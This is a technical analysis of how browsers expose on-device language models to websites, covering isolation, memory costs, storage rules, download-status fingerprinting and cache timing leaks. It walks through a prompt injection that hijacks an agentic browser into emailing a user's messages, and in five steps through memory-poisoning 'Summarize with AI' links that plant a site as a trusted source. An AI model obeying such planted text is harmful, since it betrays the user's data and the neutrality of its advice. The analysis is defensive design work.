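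An assistant does have authority. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, gives an example from BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. The user has a news article in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the assistant to email a summary of the article. The assistant reads the article, has a model write the summary and sends it from the user's account. The browser has to let information cross between the two sites to do what the user asked.

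Suppose the article contains a sentence telling assistants to send the user's latest emails to a certain address. If the model follows it, the request to Gmail comes from the assistant, which is allowed to use Gmail, so a check on the request's origin finds nothing wrong. The assistant has become a confused deputy, a program with authority that is misled into using it for someone who lacks it. Running the model in a tightly restricted process wouldn't help either, because the attack uses a function the assistant needs for its work. The browser would have to make the assistant's permissions depend on the user's task and on whose text the model has read. Google has moved in this direction with its limits on Chrome's own assistant.

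Cross-site scripting is a similar problem that the web has had for decades. An attacker gets a website to include the attacker's script in one of its pages, for example through a reader's comment, and the browser runs the script with the website's authority. Site isolation doesn't address this, as Reis and colleagues say, because the script arrives as part of the site's own page. Websites prevent it by encoding comments so that browsers don't run them as code. That works because HTML has fixed rules for where a script starts. Models have no equally firm rule for distinguishing instructions from the text they are meant to process, so developers can't prevent prompt injection in the same way.

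Another practice from sandbox design, treating a component as hostile once it has accepted outside input, does carry over to models. It means treating everything a session produces as if anyone whose text is in its context could have written it. When the recipe site has a session to itself, the rule causes no loss, because the site could have written the answer itself. The rule restricts an assistant much more. Taken literally, it would stop BrowserOS from sending the summary without the user's approval, since the news site might have written the email.

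### What a separate copy would cost

Site isolation was practical because duplicating a renderer process takes few resources. The most direct equivalent for a model would be a separate copy for each site, but browsers don't do this because a model like Phi-4-mini, the one in Edge, takes too many resources to duplicate.

Two things take up most of the memory: the weights and the KV cache. Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, the model's public download page, lists 7.69 GB of files, nearly all of it weights. That fits the model's size, since 3.8 billion weights at 2 bytes each come to 7.6 GB. The size of the KV cache depends on the length of the context and the design of the model:

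bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 counts the key and the value. Heads are parts of a layer that examine the earlier text in parallel, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the model has 32 layers and 8 KV heads. It represents each token by 3,072 numbers, divided among 24 query heads, so the head dimension is 3,072 / 24 = 128. With 2 bytes per value, the result is

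2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

A session with 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, needs 524 MB of cache. It would need three times as much if each query head had its own KV head instead of sharing one with two others.

With *N* sites, separate copies need *N* × (weights + cache), while a shared copy needs weights + *N* × cache. The table gives the totals for sessions of 4,000 tokens. The two-site case is the clinic and the recipe site. In the measurements by Reis and colleagues, the median number of open sites was six, and the top 1% of users had roughly 42 open. The right-hand columns assume that the browser's maker has compressed the weights to half a byte each, or 1.9 GB in total, and left the cache uncompressed.

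| Sites with a session | One copy per site | Shared weights | One copy per site, compressed | Shared weights, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.4 GB | 8.7 GB | 4.8 GB | 2.9 GB |
| 6 | 49.3 GB | 10.8 GB | 14.5 GB | 5.0 GB |
| 42 | 345 GB | 29.7 GB | 102 GB | 23.9 GB |

The rows for 6 and 42 sites are extreme cases, because most open sites won't be using the model. But even two uncompressed copies would fill nearly all the memory of a 16 GB laptop. One copy of the weights takes as much memory as about 180 median renderer processes did in 2018. Google left site isolation off on low-memory phones because of a far smaller increase in memory use, so browser makers seem very unlikely to accept this one.

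Sites can share a model's weights without weakening the separation of their text, as long as no site can change the weights. An operating system can enforce this by letting several processes read the same region of memory and none of them write to it. In principle, each site could then have its own model process, with a private context and KV cache and the same read-only weights. The operating system would keep the sites separate, instead of relying on bookkeeping inside one process, and this would take much less memory than giving each site its own copy of the model. Each process would still need some working memory, and sharing weights on a graphics processor may be harder because it depends on the hardware and its drivers.

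The model can still be customised if its weights are read-only. Microsoft's multimodal version of Phi-4-mini leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of extra weights for images and another for speech. The set for images has 370 million weights, which would take 0.74 GB at 2 bytes each. A browser could use the same method to adapt the model to one site, and keep the extra weights private to that site, just as it would the site's context.

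Once sites share the weights, their caches can take up more memory than the model itself. With compressed weights, four sessions of 4,000 tokens are enough for this to happen. A single session that used Phi-4-mini's full context of 128K tokens would need 17.2 GB of cache, more than twice the size of the uncompressed weights. A browser therefore has to limit the length of sessions or delete the caches of idle ones. Deleting a cache loses no information, because the browser can keep the text, perhaps 16 KB for 4,000 tokens, and recompute the cache when the site sends its next prompt. Recomputing it takes time, so one site's long session could slow another site's next answer. Letting sites with identical text share a cache would save memory, but the recipe site could then infer from a quick answer that somebody had already sent the model the same text.

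## Keeping one site's prompts out of the model's later answers

A browser can delete a session's KV cache and still have the session's text somewhere else. That does no harm to other sites as long as the model never reads the text while answering them. A browser, or an assistant that uses the same model, could keep a prompt in any of six places:

| Where the text stays | How the clinic's letter could reach someone else | What prevents it |
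|---|---|---|
| Session context | The browser reuses the clinic's session for the recipe site | An empty context for every new session |
| Cloned session | The clinic's page clones a session that contains one patient's letter and uses the clone for the next patient | Cloning only sessions that have never contained private text |
| Weights or adapter | Training on the letter changes the answers of everyone who uses the same weights | No training on user input |
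| Retrieval store | Software looks up the letter and adds it to the recipe site's context | No store of user input that the model can search |
| Persistent memory | An assistant saves a fact from the letter and adds it to later conversations | No shared memory in sessions that websites open |
| Log | A model gains access to the log | Keeping the log where no model can read it |

### Sessions and clones

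According to Mozilla's MDN guide *Using the Prompt API*, the browser keeps all of a session's prompts and replies together so that the model can hold a conversation. By default, it doesn't keep them when it reloads, so a website that wants to resume an old conversation has to save the text itself and supply it to a new session. Google's *Best practices for session management with the Prompt API* links to a demonstration in which several conversations continue after the browser restarts. If a site saves the text in the browser, the storage key separates it from other sites' data.

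The Summarizer carries less over from one request to the next. *Writing Assistance APIs*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification for the Summarizer, Writer and Rewriter, bases a summary on the submitted text, the chosen options and any background notes from the page. It doesn't include texts the page submitted earlier. If the clinic summarises two patients' letters with the same Summarizer, nothing in the first letter should affect the second summary, so the browser shouldn't pass both letters through one continuing conversation.

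With the Prompt API, the clinic's developers have to keep the letters apart themselves. Microsoft recommends cloning a session to start afresh, but Mozilla agrees with Google that a clone copies all of the session's context. An example in Mozilla's *LanguageModel* points to a safer method. A page keeps a copy of its session as a checkpoint, tries to add a very large document and goes back to the checkpoint if the document doesn't fit. The clinic could use checkpoints for privacy:

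1. Open a session that contains only the clinic's instructions.
2. Clone it for each letter, and submit the letter to the clone.
3. Destroy the clone when the summary is finished.

This works whichever description of cloning a browser follows, because the session being cloned has never contained a letter.

A mistake with clones stays within one website, since the Prompt API's specification gives a page no way to pass a session to another origin. Destroying a session may not erase its data. In an early draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group says that browsers "should" release a destroyed session's resources unless other operations need them. Releasing memory only makes it available for reuse, so the browser must also prevent later sessions from reading its old contents.

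### The rule on user input

The specification's central rule, in section 6.4 of the December 2025 text, is that browsers must not train or fine-tune models on user input, or otherwise store it "in a way that models can consult in the future". The Prompt API's specification requires browsers to follow the same rule. Neither document is a W3C standard, so browser makers can choose whether to follow the rule.

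The Web Machine Learning Community Group gives two reasons, and calls both kinds of leak unacceptable:

- **Web pages could learn about the user.** Suppose someone uses the browser's own AI features to write to relatives about a pregnancy, and the browser trains the model on the letters. A shop could then ask the model to choose products for this visitor and get a list of prams.
- **One site could learn what the user did on another.** If the model could consult the clinic's letter, the recipe site could ask it for a suitable menu and infer a kidney disease from the answer.

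Both reasons are about secrecy and don't cover a site that plants text to change what the model later tells somebody else, although planting needs the same kind of storage. Read literally, "user input" might also exclude instructions written by the recipe site, or the model's own answers. A browser that discarded the letter but kept the summary would still have the diagnosis. The rule blocks all three flows from the isolation requirement only if "user input" means everything in a session, including the site's instructions and the model's replies.

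**Training** is the hardest kind of storage to undo. In the formula f(W, c, z), training on the clinic's letter replaces the weights W with W + Δ, where the change Δ depends on the letter. The recipe site then gets answers from f(W + Δ, c, z), and giving it a separate context c doesn't remove Δ. The browser can't find the letter in the weights and delete it, so it would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

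An adapter is a small set of extra weights that also adds a Δ, but software can load it for one party and leave it out for another. Microsoft lets developers load their own adapters into Phi Silica, the language model built into Windows. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) explains that Google uses adapters to fit its model to particular apps. Adapters comply with the rule as long as nobody trains them on users' prompts. The software must also unload the clinic's adapter before it answers the recipe site. Otherwise the recipe site might recognise the style of a medical summary and work out who had used the model before it.

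**A retrieval store** doesn't change the model's weights. The software saves texts, searches them for passages related to each new prompt, and adds what it finds to the context. The specification gives this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, as its example of forbidden storage. If the recipe site asked which foods its reader should avoid, the search could find the sentence about kidney disease in the clinic's letter and add it to the recipe site's context, even with fixed weights and a new session.

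A log complies with the rule as long as no model can read it. Test versions of Microsoft Edge have a setting that lets developers log debugging information about the on-device model. The log doesn't affect any answer by itself. But if the user later installs an assistant that can search the computer's files, the assistant can retrieve the log's contents into its context. A browser that keeps prompts in a log therefore has to control which programs can open it, perhaps by encrypting it.

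The rule also applies if the browser sends prompts to a cloud service. The specification doesn't regard cloud processing as a significant privacy risk in itself, because a website can already send its users' data to any server. But it warns developers who have promised not to share certain information with third parties. The clinic may well have made such a promise. The group is considering whether to give developers control over where the model runs.

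### Models that come with the operating system

The rule is harder to follow with a model provided by the operating system, because the browser doesn't control what the system stores. Section 7.3 of the specification allows browsers to use such models, which can save disk space and give the user similar results in different programs. The browser remains responsible for all the privacy and security requirements, and the specification emphasizes the rule on user input.

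An operating system separates apps, and a browser is one app, so the clinic's prompt and the recipe site's prompt both come from Chrome or Opera. If the system kept one running context per app, the user's email program and browser would have separate contexts, but all the websites would share the browser's. The browser's prompts need to be separated by session or by request.

On Android, Gemini Nano runs in AICore, a system service that all apps share. Google promises that AICore keeps requests separate. According to Zhang and Couque, it handles each request independently, processes requests from only one app at a time, and keeps no record of inputs or outputs. Google's *Gemini Nano* repeats the promises about isolating requests and keeping no record. If these promises hold, nothing from the clinic's request remains when the recipe site's arrives, even though AICore can't distinguish between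 origins. The browser then only has to build each request from a single session's text.

Websites may soon depend on this promise. In April 2026 Bogadi wrote that the Chrome team was prototyping a version of the Prompt API for Android that uses the system's model. The same model can handle private messages. Zhang and Couque describe a keyboard that suggests replies. Code in a protected part of Android reads the conversation and passes it to Gemini Nano, so the keyboard app never has direct access to the messages. A model shared in this way breaks Jones's no-contact rule, which would keep websites away from any AI that interacts with the user. It can still satisfy noninterference if every request really is independent.

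Apple's *Transcript*, a page for app developers, states that a new session with Apple's model doesn't contain the state of a previous one, although an app can start a session with entries copied from another. The browser therefore has to keep websites separate. When Opera gives websites access to the model on a Mac, it has to open a new session for each site and copy no entries between sites.

Apple has since made it easier for an app to pass text between models. *Build agentic app experiences with the Foundation Models framework* (Hornberger and O'Neill, 2026) presents two patterns. In "baton-pass", one model hands the whole conversation to another. In "phone-a-friend", a model sends a question to a short-lived session with a separate transcript and gets back only the answer. An app that handled text from several websites would need "phone-a-friend", and even then the answer could contain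 text from the site. Apps can also temporarily remove private entries before passing the conversation to a less private model, but the original entries stay in the session.

Microsoft promises less for Phi Silica. Its transparency note says that prompts and answers stay on the device, and advises developers not to log them without the user's consent. The note contains no promise to keep one app's requests out of another's answers. A browser maker that wanted to offer Phi Silica to websites would need that assurance from Microsoft, because a browser may not be able to inspect the tokens the system's model receives. Edge avoids the problem for now by giving websites Phi-4-mini, which it downloads itself.

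### Text from the browser in a ChatGPT history

The architecture group's members disagreed about whether it was a bug when text from an input field, processed with Apple's AI features, turned up in one member's ChatGPT history. The companies' documentation suggests that it was a feature. Apple's writing tools can send requests to ChatGPT through an extension that is off until the user enables it. What happens next depends on whether the user has signed in:

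| | Without a ChatGPT account | With a ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | OpenAI must not keep requests or answers, unless the law requires it | OpenAI saves them in the user's chat history |
| Training | Not allowed | Allowed, unless the user's settings prevent it |

The terms are in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* and OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*. Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* gives the history as a reason to sign in. The member had probably linked an account.

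That doesn't make the behaviour suitable for text from websites, because the user signs in once, in the system's settings, and that choice then covers text from every page where they call up ChatGPT. Someone who linked an account to save recipes might not expect a letter from their clinic to go into the same history.

The member also asked what happens in private browsing, where people expect the browser not to keep a record of what they did. The group's minutes mention worries that text from a private window could end up in a permanent history, and that what ChatGPT has learned about the user could shape its answers in the private window.

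ChatGPT's Temporary Chat keeps conversations out of the user's account and out of the training of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI describes it as an option in ChatGPT's own apps and website, so opening a private browser window probably doesn't turn it on. A browser could run its own AI features without an account or saved memory in private windows. For the operating system's writing tools to do the same, the system would have to know that the window is private.

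### How websites plant text in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants have persistent memory, which means they save preferences, facts and instructions from one conversation and use them in later ones. The rule on user input forbids this for websites' sessions. With persistent memory, a user who wants short answers has to say so only once, but anyone who can write to the memory gains a lasting influence over the answers.

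Companies have tried to exploit this. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days, and found 50 different prompts meant to plant promotional text in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health services and recipe sites. If the recipe site in the example did this, it would work as follows:

1. The site adds a "Summarize with AI" button to its page. The button is a link to an assistant's website, and the link's address contains a complete prompt.
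2. A reader clicks the button. The assistant opens with the prompt already filled in and runs it.
3. The prompt asks for the summary that the reader expects. It also tells the assistant to remember the recipe site as a trusted source.
4. The assistant saves this as if the reader had stated a preference.
5. Weeks later, the reader asks the assistant what to eat with a kidney disease. The saved preference is in the context, and the assistant recommends the recipe site.

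The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because any page may link to any other and the recipe site never reads the assistant's page. Separate sessions don't prevent it either, because persistent memory is meant to carry information between them.

All the companies were real businesses, and some of the sites looked professional. Creating the buttons took little skill, because free software generates them. Its makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The harm could go beyond advertising. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable might also treat strangers' comments there as reliable.

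The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It did show, using an invented website, that such a link could get the site listed as a trusted source in an assistant's memory. But results differed between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. All the links came from email, so the numbers don't show how common the buttons are on the web.

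Microsoft's defences for its own assistant include filtering out known attack patterns, distinguishing the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users see and delete saved memories. Deleting memories helps only users who think to check them, and even then, an entry calling a recipe site trustworthy looks much like a preference the user might have expressed. Filters can miss new wordings. For example, Microsoft's suggested searches for suspicious links look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", which an attacker can avoid.

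Tracking who wrote the text would be more reliable. A prompt that arrives in a link from the recipe site is the site's text, even though it appears in the box where the user normally types. An assistant could answer such a prompt but save nothing from it unless the user approved the specific entry.

### Would a separate memory for each origin be enough?

Users have good reasons to want some of what the rule forbids. W3C's draft on user agents says that a user agent serves its user and no other party on the web. A browser that retains nothing can fail that user. In the architecture group's discussion, one member noted that a model limited to the current page couldn't answer questions about the user's earlier dealings with a site. Another thought that users might want a log, perhaps to see what resources the model had used.

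The browser can show how much computing each website has used by saving only the site's name, the time and the amount, not the prompts. If the user also wants the text of the prompts, the browser can save it where the user can read it but the model can't.

The model needs a memory to answer questions about earlier visits, and the browser could keep a separate one for each origin. The recipe site's sessions would read and write only that site's memory. The proof of noninterference would still hold, because the recipe site's context would consist of its own memory and its new prompts, neither of which would depend on what the clinic had sent.

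A memory of this kind would need the same protection as other website data. The browser would have to label it with the full storage key, delete it along with the site's other data, and start every private window with an empty memory.

Section 6.4 would forbid even a separate memory for each origin, because it makes no exception for input that returns only to the origin it came from. Neither of its two reasons would apply, since the memory would reveal nothing to other sites and would give each site only what it already had. The specification already lets browsers separate downloaded models by storage key, which is a similar solution, so an exception for separate memories would be reasonable. It would add little for websites, which can already save conversations themselves, but it would give users one place to inspect and delete the model's memories.

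Such a memory would still have weaknesses. Two people who share a computer may visit the same clinic's website, and the origin is the same for both. Many origins also contain text by a large number of authors. If a webmail site asks the model to summarise the inbox, a single hostile email could plant an instruction in the site's memory and distort every later summary. The damage would stay within that origin, but a person's email covers much of their life.

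Separate memories also can't provide the personalisation that people may want most. A user with a nut allergy would like to mention it once and have the model take it into account on every recipe site, which requires a memory that belongs to the user. The browser could save only what the user had typed or confirmed, use this memory in the user's own conversations, and leave it out of every session that a website opens. A recipe site would then learn about the allergy only if the user chose to tell it. An assistant that reads the site's page with the user's memory in the same context needs further safeguards, because text on the page might cause it to reveal the allergy.

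## Download status and model version as signals between sites

Even if the model keeps nothing the clinic sends it, the recipe site can notice that somebody has used the model. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano the first time any website uses one of the browser's AI functions, according to Chrome for Developers' *Writer API*. If the recipe site's first request works without a download, another site has probably already used one of these functions.

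That fact alone reveals little about the user, but it can contribute to a fingerprint. *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (Doty and Ritter, 2025) defines fingerprinting as a site's ability to identify or recognise a visitor through settings or other observable characteristics. Users usually can't clear a fingerprint as they can cookies. One site could also send a message to a cooperating site by starting a download that the other checks for.

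### The four availability values

A page checks on the model by calling `availability()`, which needs no click and starts no download. The answer is one of four values:

| Value | Meaning | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `unavailable` | The browser can't do the task, or the page lacks permission | Weak hardware |
| `downloadable` | The browser must download something first | No site has used this feature on the device |
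| `downloading` | A download has started but not finished | Another site has recently asked for the same thing |
| `available` | Everything is ready | A site, or the browser itself, has already caused the download |

A task may need several components, such as a base model and extra weights for French. The browser returns one status for all of them, which is `available` only if every component is ready. A page can test the components separately by changing the options in its request.

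### Attacks on the download status, and the defences

**Masking** stops pages from silently checking the status as they load. The Web Machine Learning Community Group suggests that browsers answer `downloadable` even if the model is already present or downloading. The browser would keep a separate mask for each combination of API, options and storage key, and lift it once a site with that storage key started a download or opened a session. The clinic would then see the true status of the Summarizer it uses, while the recipe site would still see `downloadable`.

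A browser that masks the download status it reports to each site must reset the masks when the user clears the site's other data. Otherwise a site could use the masks in place of a cookie. It could unmask nine particular combinations of options by opening Summarizers with them, and later recognise the user by checking which nine were unmasked.

Masking leaves `unavailable` visible, so a page can still learn about the hardware. Chrome sometimes hides that status by accident. In the discussion of Bogadi's message, Reilly Grant explained that Chrome can't determine before the download whether the model will accept images or sound, so it returns `downloadable` where `unavailable` would be correct. Grant's team is working on a fix, which will help developers but also reveal more about the device to websites.

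The function `create()` opens a session, but it can start a download only after the user has clicked on the page (**user activation**). This requirement is meant to stop pages from getting around the mask by opening sessions and watching what happens. A page that reads the status this way also changes it, because the download moves it from `downloadable` to `downloading` and then to `available`. The next site can't read the original value, so the status makes a poor fingerprint. One site can still use it to send a message to another, because the message only has to be read once.

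The defence has a gap, at least in the December 2025 text. `create()` uses the true status, and it checks for a click only if that status is `downloadable`. A shared browser test, *Writer Create User Activation*, covers the same case. So the recipe site could call `create()` as soon as its page loads, before any click:

1. If the model is absent, the call fails with the error `NotAllowedError`. Nothing downloads, and the site can try again tomorrow.
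2. If the model is present, the call succeeds.

The site has read the status without the user's help and without changing it. A browser could prevent this by making `create()` treat the model as `downloadable` for every site that still has a mask, so that the call fails in both cases. Websites would then need a click before first using the model, even if it was already on the device.

The Summarizer's rule is also lenient because a single click at any time since the page loaded allows any number of downloads. The specification has a stricter option, which requires a new, recent click for each download.

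**Not letting pages cancel downloads** prevents a site from reading the status and then restoring it. If cancelling returned the status to `downloadable`, a site could start a download, see what happened, cancel it and repeat the test later. The specification lets a page stop waiting, but the browser should keep what it has downloaded so far, even after a restart. The browser may pause the download, and it should treat the download the same way if the page moves to another address. The user may still cancel, because a site can't control that.

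**Preventing pages from causing evictions** blocks a slower version of the same trick. Suppose a browser supports 100 translation directions but keeps only the 30 it used most recently. A page could request 30 new ones, which would push out the stored ones and reset their status to `downloadable`. The group suggests refusing new downloads when space runs short and never deleting old ones because of something a page did. This gives priority to whichever sites come first. It might also let one site signal another by filling the space, since the second site could notice that its own download fails.

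### Model versions

A site can identify the model version it is using by sending a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers with those it has collected from each version. The specification withholds the version number and download size, but it can't prevent this comparison. Pages receive download progress only as a fraction, in steps of 1/65,536. At 20 megabits per second, a 5 GiB download takes about 36 minutes, which allows about 43,000 updates at one every 50 milliseconds. That is fewer than the number of steps, so the fraction still changes at nearly every update.

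The main defence is to tie the model's version to the browser's. Websites can already read the browser's version, so if every copy of Chrome 148 had the same model, identifying the model would give them no new information. But Chrome updates its model separately, and Grant mentioned that it had moved from Gemini Nano 2 to 3 during the trial of the Prompt API. While such an update rolls out, people with the same browser version have different models. A browser that relies on the operating system's model may have no control over the model's version.

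If the model version is strictly tied to the browser version, each new browser version could make the old model unusable and return the status to `downloadable`, which gives websites a new signal. A browser can avoid this by using the old model until the new one arrives, but users who are slow to update then belong to a small, recognisable group for a while.

Letting websites choose a model would reveal much more. With the browser extension AiBrow, a site names a model, and the extension downloads it and makes it available to all sites. At a W3C meeting in May (*WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026), the chair, Anssi Kostiainen, said that this design could allow fingerprinting and tracking between sites. Grant called model selection a "non-starter" because sites could detect which models the user has. With a catalogue of 20 models, a site could get up to 20 yes-or-no answers about which ones are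 on the device.

At the same meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot suggested that each browser could download one of several models, so that developers couldn't tune their websites to a single one. This would weaken the defence on versions. If a browser picked at random from *N* models and kept its choice, any site that tested the model's behaviour would gain log₂ *N* bits of identifying information, or 2 bits for four models. This information would be the same on every site until the browser changed models.

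### How much the status can reveal

Each bit of information halves the group of people a visitor could belong to. The Web Machine Learning Community Group estimates that the download status would provide about 6.6 bits if a browser had separate extra weights for each Summarizer setting. There are four types of summary, two formats and three lengths, which makes 24 combinations, and the estimate matches

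log₂(24 × 4) = log₂ 96 ≈ 6.6 bits.

A page can ask about all 24 combinations, so the relevant count is of possible lists of 24 statuses, not pairs of one combination and one status. If each status could independently take any of its four possible values, there would be 4²⁴ = 2⁴⁸ possible lists, so a list could carry at most 48 bits of information. Doty and Ritter say that 30-some bits are enough to identify every person.

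Real browsers expose far less, for several reasons:

- If one model handles all 24 combinations, their statuses always match, and the page gets at most 2 bits. Chrome seems to have worked this way when Denicola described it.
- `unavailable` usually reflects the hardware and so applies to all the combinations, while `downloading` lasts only minutes. Most of the time, each set of weights is simply present or absent, which lowers the limit to 24 bits.
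- Most sets would be absent on most devices. If each had a 2% chance of being present, independently of the others, the list would provide 3.4 bits on average.

The status reveals even less if the browser downloads the model before any website requests it. The blogger Ott wrote in 2026 that Chrome had put its 4 GB model on people's computers without asking and would download it again if they removed it. Where that is true, a site can infer almost nothing from `available` about which other sites someone has visited.

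Averages can hide the risk to a few people, though. If one visitor in 1,000 has a download in progress, seeing `downloading` gives a site about 10 bits of identifying information about that visitor. Doty and Ritter similarly point out that a single bit is enough to identify someone if it is true of nobody else.

DataDome's *How Chrome's New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* reports that, in the traffic this bot-detection company observed, 4% could run the Summarizer, 50% couldn't, and 46% gave no defined result, presumably because many browsers lack the API. Among those with a result, about 7% could run it. Learning whether one of these visitors can run it gives 0.4 bits of identifying information on average, but 3.8 bits if the visitor can.

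These numbers are weak evidence about ordinary users. DataDome sells a product that uses such signals, and its traffic probably includes many bots. It also counts `downloadable` and `available` together, so its figures don't show how much one site's download reveals to another. They do show why masking, which leaves `unavailable` visible, is an incomplete defence. DataDome adds that the Prompt API requires more graphics memory for sound than for text, so a site that checks each separately can sort devices into finer groups.

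### Separate, repeated and faked downloads

A browser could also require a separate download for every site. The table compares the burden if six sites use Chrome's 4.27 GB model on a 20-megabit-per-second connection, where each download takes about 28 minutes.

| Method | Data downloaded | Disk space | Waits of 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One download for all sites | 4.27 GB | 4.27 GB | 1 |
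| One download and one copy per storage key | 25.6 GB | 25.6 GB | 6 |
| A new download per storage key, but one copy on disk | 25.6 GB | 4.27 GB | 6 |
| One real download, then faked ones | 4.27 GB | 4.27 GB | 6 |

Giving each site a separate copy of the model provides the strongest protection, because the model then follows the same rules as the site's other stored data. Separate copies may suit small models, such as those that detect a text's language. For a large language model, keeping one shared copy but repeating the download for each site saves disk space. It still uses a lot of data, which matters to anyone with a monthly limit.

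Faked downloads save data as well, but websites can detect them. While it waits for the model, the recipe site can download a large file of its own and measure the speed. A real model download would compete for the connection and slow the file down. If the file arrives at full speed, the model download is probably fake and the model was already on the device.

If the browser makes the fake download last as long as the real one did, a site can also use the duration to signal to another site. The site that triggers the real download can slow it by loading large files at the same time, perhaps stretching it from 28 minutes to 56. Another site later sees a 56-minute fake download and reads it as a "yes". With eight distinguishable durations, the first site could send 3 bits. Basing the fake download's duration on the current connection speed would prevent this signaling, but the speed test would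 still expose the download as fake.

### Language packs

Translation models can reveal more personal information than a fingerprint does. *Client-side translation with AI* (Nalpas, Baheux and Klepper, 2024) explains that Chrome downloads language packs on demand. Microsoft says that Edge also does this and shares the packs across all websites. *Translator and Language Detector APIs* (Denicola), an early draft of the specification, gives each direction of translation its own availability status.

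Suppose the clinic's site translates its chat from English into Kurdish for one patient. If the recipe site can tell that the English–Kurdish pack is on the device, it can guess that someone who uses the device speaks Kurdish. In some countries, that information is dangerous. The risk remains even though thousands of other people have the same pack, because the pack still reveals a language its user likely speaks.

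The Summarizer could leak similar information. The Web Machine Learning Community Group gives the example of a browser that can already summarise traditional Chinese but needs a download for simplified Chinese. Unless the browser masks the download status, a page could check both and perhaps guess which region the user's family comes from.

For such cases the group suggests faking a download when the pack is already present. If `create()` takes two or three seconds and reports progress, the site can't be sure whether the pack is new. How well this works depends on how often the site can recognise a fake. Suppose 1% of visitors have the Kurdish pack, and a speed test flags 80% of fake downloads but also 10% of real ones. The chance that a flagged visitor has the pack is

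(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%.

The user can still plausibly deny having the pack, although the site now considers it more than seven times as likely as before that they have it. Without the fake download, the pack would load at once and the site would be nearly certain that the user had it.

Another approach is to limit which languages a site can request. The on-device speech recognition proposal described in W3C TAG's *On-device Web Speech API* requires the user's permission for language packs that don't match their preferred language. For the Prompt API, the TAG tentatively suggested downloading the languages the user understands, and possibly the page's own, together with the main model. A site could still probe by changing its page's language on every visit, but people would be more likely to notice. This approach wouldn't suit a translator, since people mostly need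 one for languages they don't understand.

### Should websites see downloads at all?

In November 2025 Cáceres reported the architecture group's more basic objection that a website shouldn't be able to check whether a browser-wide component exists or watch it download. The browser would instead ask the user, stating the model's size and the space left afterwards, and would show the download's progress itself.

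To make it harder for two sites to identify a user by comparing progress, the specification counts only the data still to come. If the recipe site joins a download that is 90% complete, its progress starts at 0. But two cooperating sites can convert one fraction to the other. If the second site joins when the first one's fraction is *p*, and the first one's fraction later reaches *f*, the second site sees

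*g* = (*f* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.9, the download progress shown to the second site is 50% when the first site's is 95%. The download stalls and finishes at the same times on both sites, so their servers could match the two visits. The group's objection therefore holds against this defence. The attack works only if both pages are open during the download. Doty and Ritter note that matching simultaneous events is useful only when sites can't already link the visits, for example by network address. The main risk is to someone who sends two tabs through different connections to prevent them from being linked.

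Hiding the download status and progress would stop this attack but wouldn't completely hide the model. A site can still tell whether the model was already there by whether a session takes two seconds or 28 minutes to open. Asking the user only when a download is necessary has the same weakness, because a page could infer from the lack of delay that the model was present. To prevent that, the browser would have to ask for every new site, even when it had nothing to download.

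Developers would lose some control. Google advises them to tell users how a download is progressing, and a site with access to that information can offer a cloud service during a half-hour wait. Cáceres had already argued that a developer may not be in a position to decide when to download, since the user might be travelling or have a limited data plan.

The current specification already allows a browser to adopt most of the architecture group's proposal. The browser can keep the download status masked, ask the user before downloading the model, show the progress itself and send pages fake progress. The safest rule would be that, until the user approves a site, `availability()` and `create()` respond the same way whether or not the model is on the device. Opera's WebAI already asks users to approve each site.

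## Leaks through shared memory, caches and timing

Even if a browser hides its downloads and gives every site a separate session, the sessions still share processors and memory. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* recommends separate sessions but says to expect side channels to leak some information about earlier inputs.

### How a fast first word reveals earlier text

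A model first processes the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. The wait for the first word depends mostly on how long the prompt takes to process and on any queue. If the software still has the KV cache of an earlier prompt that began with the same text, it can skip processing that text again. The match has to start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Two prompts that differ in their first word therefore can't share cached work, even if the rest is identical.

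Suppose a laptop processes 500 tokens a second. A prompt of 1,000 new tokens takes 1,000 / 500 = 2 seconds before the first word appears. If the cache already holds the first 900 tokens, the model has only 100 left to process, and the wait falls to 0.2 seconds.

Suppose the clinic's site has the model summarise a public leaflet on kidney disease for a patient. Later, the recipe site asks for a summary of the same leaflet with its last paragraph changed, using the same options. If the browser shares its KV cache between sites, the first word arrives after 0.2 seconds instead of 2, and the recipe site learns that someone on this device has had the model process that leaflet. Making clocks less precise, as browsers did against Spectre, can't hide a difference of 1.8 seconds. The recipe site's summary is the same as it would have been without the clinic's request, so the equation for answers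 still holds.

An attacker who doesn't know the text has to guess it piece by piece. The recipe site could start with the standard opening of the clinic's letters, add a possible next word, and check whether the answer comes slightly sooner. Once it has found that word, it moves on to the next. With 1,000 candidates for each of three words, this takes at most 3,000 guesses, compared with a billion to try every combination. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of earlier attacks on servers, including EarlyBird, which succeeded 89% of the time and needed about 113 requests per token.

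On the laptop in the example, this would be harder than recognising a leaflet. One more token in the cache saves only 2 milliseconds, which ordinary delays can easily hide. Repeating a guess doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache, so the second is fast whether or not the guess was right. Clearing the cache between attempts would also remove the letter.

### Separate caches, selective sharing and delayed answers

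The simplest defence is to keep a separate cache for each user of a server or, in a browser, for each storage key. Text sent by others then can't speed up a site's answers, but the model has to process the same text again for every party that sends it.

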